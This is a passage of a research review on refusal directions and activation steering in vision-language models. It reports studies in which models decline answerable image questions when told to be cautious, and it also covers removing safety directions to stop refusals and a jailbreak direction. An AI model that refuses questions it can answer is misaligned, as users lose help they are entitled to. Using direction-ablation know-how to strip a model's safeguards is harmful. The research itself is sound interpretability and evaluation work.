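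As with Wei and colleagues' jailbreak direction, successful steering can't establish that the model recognised harm. D'Incà and colleagues applied MARS to LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts, and its refusals of ViSU's unsafe images rose by 28.1 percentage points. They take this as evidence that even weakly trained models contain hidden representations of safety, but Yang and colleagues made a smaller LLaVA refuse harmless school questions. LLaVA-1.5-13B continued to accept safe images, which is better evidence of recognition because it means the text direction already distinguished safe from unsafe images before steering.

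There is also a mathematical reason for caution about what a steering direction represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that many different vectors can have the same effect. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector $v$ on the logits $o$ is approximately linear:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

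The matrix $J$ describes how the logits respond to each number in the hidden state. If a vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then adding $v + v_0$ to the hidden state has the same effect on them as adding the steering vector $v$ alone. For example, if the logits depend only on the first of two numbers, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer the model identically, although they point in very different directions (their cosine similarity is 0.20). A researcher therefore can't tell from successful steering which of the two, if either, the model uses to represent a concept.

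Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on two text-only models with traits such as politeness and formality, but not refusal. They calculated steering vectors by two methods, and the pairs had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but affected the models' answers similarly. This evidence is weaker than the mathematics, because two vectors would also look equivalent if neither had much effect. That explanation is plausible because the two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 pointed partly away from each other.

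The direction used in MARS could therefore control refusal without being the model's own representation of refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested text models by asking a steered model whether a request was harmful, and the same test would work with images. If steering along the text direction made a VLM call a harmless photograph harmful, the direction would affect its judgement of harm. If the model refused to describe the photograph but still called it harmless, the direction would affect only the decision to refuse.

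## Declining when the image cannot answer the question

A VLM should decline harmful questions, such as how to break into the house in a photograph, and questions it can't answer from the image, such as when a shop opens if the photograph doesn't show the sign. The reasons for declining are unrelated, but both responses may begin with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If both depend on one internal signal, a defence that strengthens refusals of harmful requests will also make the model decline more ordinary questions about pictures.

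In text-only models, the two kinds of refusal seem to have partly separate directions. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly in a VLM, but two 2026 studies examined how VLMs decline harmless questions.

### Separate directions in text models

Joad and colleagues studied 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests too incomplete or vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6.

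A cosine near 0.5 is weak evidence of a shared refusal signal, because Joad and colleagues subtracted the same pool of harmless requests for ten of their 11 categories. That subtraction could produce such a cosine even if the categories had nothing in common. Suppose the average hidden state is (1, 0, 0) for harmless requests, (0, 1, 0) for harmful ones and (0, 0, 1) for incomplete ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives the directions (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.5.

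Removing a direction is a better test. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% remained for requests that were incomplete, vague, beyond the model's abilities or based on treating it as human. Those refusals must partly depend on something else. This is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. On a test pool of requests that the models had refused, removing the safety direction stopped only 1.8% to 14.1% of the refusals, depending on the model, while removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 69.5% to 87.1%.

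The directions weren't fully interchangeable for steering either. In Qwen-7B, steering along the safety direction made the model refuse at least 94% of both harmful and harmless requests. At the same strength, the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates close to the original 50%. In Gemma, however, it worked almost as well as the safety direction.

The steering direction also changed how models explained their refusals. Models steered along safety directions mentioned harm or illegality, while those steered along the direction for incomplete requests briefly expressed confusion. This matters to users because someone who learns that a photograph is too dark can take another one.

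### Telling a model when to refuse

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* tested InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 harmless questions about 176 images. The questions came from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that the accompanying image can't answer. Some are too vague, have a false premise or need context that the image lacks. Others ask for a subjective or philosophical judgement. Another model, Qwen3.5, sorted the responses into answers, refusals for lack of evidence, refusals on safety grounds and refusals without a clear reason.

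The researchers presented each question alone and with each of three instructions. The evidence instruction was to refuse if the image didn't provide enough evidence. The safety instruction was to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. The general instruction was to refuse anything that should not be answered, without saying what that might be. The table shows the share of questions refused when the instruction came before the question and when it came after.

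| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence (before / after) | 40.9% / 33.3% | 65.4% / 57.3% | 65.0% / 79.9% |
| Safety (before / after) | 27.1% / 24.2% | 32.9% / 26.8% | 33.1% / 32.3% |
| General (before / after) | 55.3% / 47.0% | 57.4% / 45.0% | 56.2% / 62.0% |

The safety instruction had little effect on the two larger models, so mentioning refusal doesn't always make a model decline more. The instruction is only a weak test of whether the two kinds of refusal share a signal, because it also told the models to answer harmless questions.

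InternVL3-2B is the exception. Its refusals nearly doubled when the safety instruction came before the question, but only 1.3% of its responses cited safety. The share citing a lack of evidence rose from 8.6% to 16.0%, so the instruction made this small model more likely to decline for a reason other than harm.

With the general instruction, at least two-thirds of each model's refusals cited a lack of evidence, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. The models evidently had some information about what was wrong with the questions, but often answered anyway when not asked to be selective.

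Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered refusals in both InternVL models and raised them by 14.9 percentage points in Qwen. Across all the instructions, the move changed whether a model answered or refused for 14% to 24% of questions. A refusal rate from a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of how often a model recognises missing evidence.

InternVL3-8B may not represent missing evidence as a single category either. Without an instruction, it refused 62.8% of the questions with false premises but only 2.6% of the subjective or philosophical ones.

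### Training and steering on unanswerable questions

The researchers also trained the models on 10,000 examples. After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused 87.7% to 94.9% of the test questions without any instruction. DPO was less consistent. It raised the rate to 88.7% for Qwen but only to 31.1% for InternVL3-8B.

After supervised fine-tuning, 27.9% of InternVL3-2B's responses combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. The model seems to have learned the wording of a refusal more reliably than it learned to withhold a guess.

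None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image, and accuracy on MMMU barely changed. These checks rule out blanket refusal, but the 176 requests were very different from the test questions. The paper acknowledges that a better check would pair each unanswerable question with a similar one that the image can answer.

To steer the models, the researchers calculated a refusal direction at the last input position from 5,000 other unanswerable questions, including both ones the model had answered and ones it had refused. All of these questions were harmless and unanswerable, so the direction should mainly reflect what makes a model refuse some of them and answer others. It can't simply represent harm or whether a question can be answered.

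As controls, they used a random direction of the same length and a direction calculated after shuffling the "answered" and "refused" labels within each category of question. Shuffling removes the link to the model's behaviour but keeps the mix of categories. The table shows the change in refusals, in percentage points, without any instruction.

| Model | Refusal direction | Random direction | Shuffled labels |
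|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | +8.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | +4.4 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +5.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The effect therefore depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model, although the researchers tried only one random direction per model. With the various instructions included, steering raised refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 points. It caused no refusals on 704 requests to describe images and changed MMMU accuracy by less than half a point.

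When steering turned an answer into a refusal, the refusal cited a lack of evidence in 43% to 82% of cases, and most of the others gave no clear reason. Steering turned at most 1.1% of responses from answers into safety refusals. In Joad and colleagues' text models, by contrast, steering along a safety direction produced talk of harm even for harmless requests. This suggests that the VLM direction differs from a harm direction, but the VLM paper doesn't compare the two or report tests on harmful requests.

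### Declining questions the model can answer

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied the opposite mistake, in which a model declines a question that the picture does answer. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision on 2,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks: VQAv2, GQA (reasoning about objects and their relations) and POPE (whether an object is in the picture).

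Each model answered the questions twice, once normally and once with what the paper calls a safety-constrained instruction, which told it to be "safe and cautious" and to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. The instruction didn't mention harmful requests, so despite the paper's title, the results are about caution when the evidence is unclear.

Without the instruction to be cautious, Qwen and LLaVA declined almost no questions and Phi declined 4% to 7%. With it, Qwen declined 32% of the VQAv2 questions, 28% of GQA and 56% of POPE. Phi declined 36% to 44%, and LLaVA 3% to 13%. In one case, Qwen had said a bus was on the street, but answered "Not visible" when told to be cautious.

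The figures probably overstate the problem, particularly for POPE. Gupta and Chakraborty counted any response containing a phrase such as "not visible" as an abstention. When they asked Qwen whether there was a car in a picture, it answered "No" without the instruction and, with it, "Not visible", which is a reasonable way of saying no.

### Whether the answer remains inside the model

Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models still have the visual evidence when they decline. To test this, they blurred each picture heavily and measured how much the blur changed the logit of the first word of the model's response, at every layer:

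$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{blurred}}$$

A large score means that the word depends on the picture. The scores stayed above the level that a complete loss of visual information would produce, whether the models answered or declined. The paper plots the scores as curves and gives no summary number. Its more detailed plots show that the picture's influence weakens in the deeper layers of Qwen and LLaVA when they decline.

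The test also measures the wrong word. Suppose Qwen responds "Not visible" to the question about the bus, and the logit of "Not" is 12 with the sharp picture and 9 with the blurred one. The difference, a score of 3, shows that the picture affected the refusal, but not that Qwen still had any information about the street. A better test would keep the cautious instruction and measure how the blur affects the logits of the words in the answer that Qwen gave without that instruction.

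A check on uncertainty has the same weakness. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that uncertainty alone doesn't explain the refusals, because the models were about as confident in their next word when they declined as when they answered. But a model can assign a high probability to the words "Not visible" while being uncertain where the bus is.

Steering gives more direct evidence. Gupta and Chakraborty calculated a refusal direction from the questions a model declined and those it answered under the cautious instruction, then subtracted it from the hidden states. The table shows the results for the two models that declined most often, with the instruction still in place.

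| Model and test | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQAv2 | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQAv2 | 34% → 39% | 44% → 33% | 22% → 28% |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33% → 45% | 40% → 30% | 27% → 25% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55% → 85% | 36% → 10% | 9% → 5% |

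On VQAv2, Qwen's correct answers rose by 18 percentage points, which suggests that it could have answered more than half of the questions it declined. On POPE, Phi's correct answers rose by 30 points while its wrong answers fell, which also supports the claim that the model still had the information.

Qwen's results on the other two tests support it less well. On GQA, steering added more wrong answers than correct ones. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions, steering raised the share of correct answers by 27 percentage points and wrong answers by 30, no better than guessing. (The reported shares after steering add up to 102%, so at least one is slightly off.) Qwen may have been right to decline many of these questions, or steering it away from "Not visible" may have pushed it towards "Yes" when the correct answer was "No".

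The paper doesn't report the models' accuracy without the cautious instruction, which would help to separate these explanations. It doesn't report a control with random directions either, even though a random direction might also stop a model from repeating a stock phrase.

### What a stronger refusal signal would cost

Gupta and Chakraborty also added the direction instead of subtracting it, which is closer to what a defence would do. On VQAv2, this raised the share of questions Qwen declined from 32% to 45%. Its correct answers fell from 63% to 51% and its wrong answers from 5% to 4%, so it lost 12 correct answers for every wrong one it avoided. On GQA, it lost eight correct answers for every three wrong ones it avoided.

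These figures apply to a direction for declining uncertain questions in a model already told to be cautious. A defence against harmful requests would use a different direction, and its effect on ordinary questions would depend on how much the two directions overlap. Steering a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce its accuracy on harmless questions, as it did for Qwen3.5 on MMMU.

A single direction could crudely control both refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions the image cannot answer, since pushing a text model far enough along any of many refusal directions makes it decline. But it would be a poor way to decide when to decline, because a developer using a single score couldn't make the model stricter about harm without also making it stricter about blurry photographs. The model might also give the user the wrong reason for declining.

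Declining for lack of evidence also has to depend on the image, because the same question may be answerable from one image but not from another. Yang and colleagues warn that steering the hidden states of text tokens can outweigh the image's contribution. Their method counters this by comparing hidden states for images that should and shouldn't lead to a refusal, and training the steering to match the difference.

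Whether VLMs have one signal or two is still open, but a fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could calculate a harm direction and a missing-evidence direction in the same VLM, using separate sets of answered questions so that a shared baseline doesn't create a false overlap. They could then remove each direction in turn and measure both kinds of refusal. If there is only one signal, removing either direction should reduce both kinds about equally. If there are two, removing the harm direction should leave the model able to say that a photograph doesn't show enough to answer the question.
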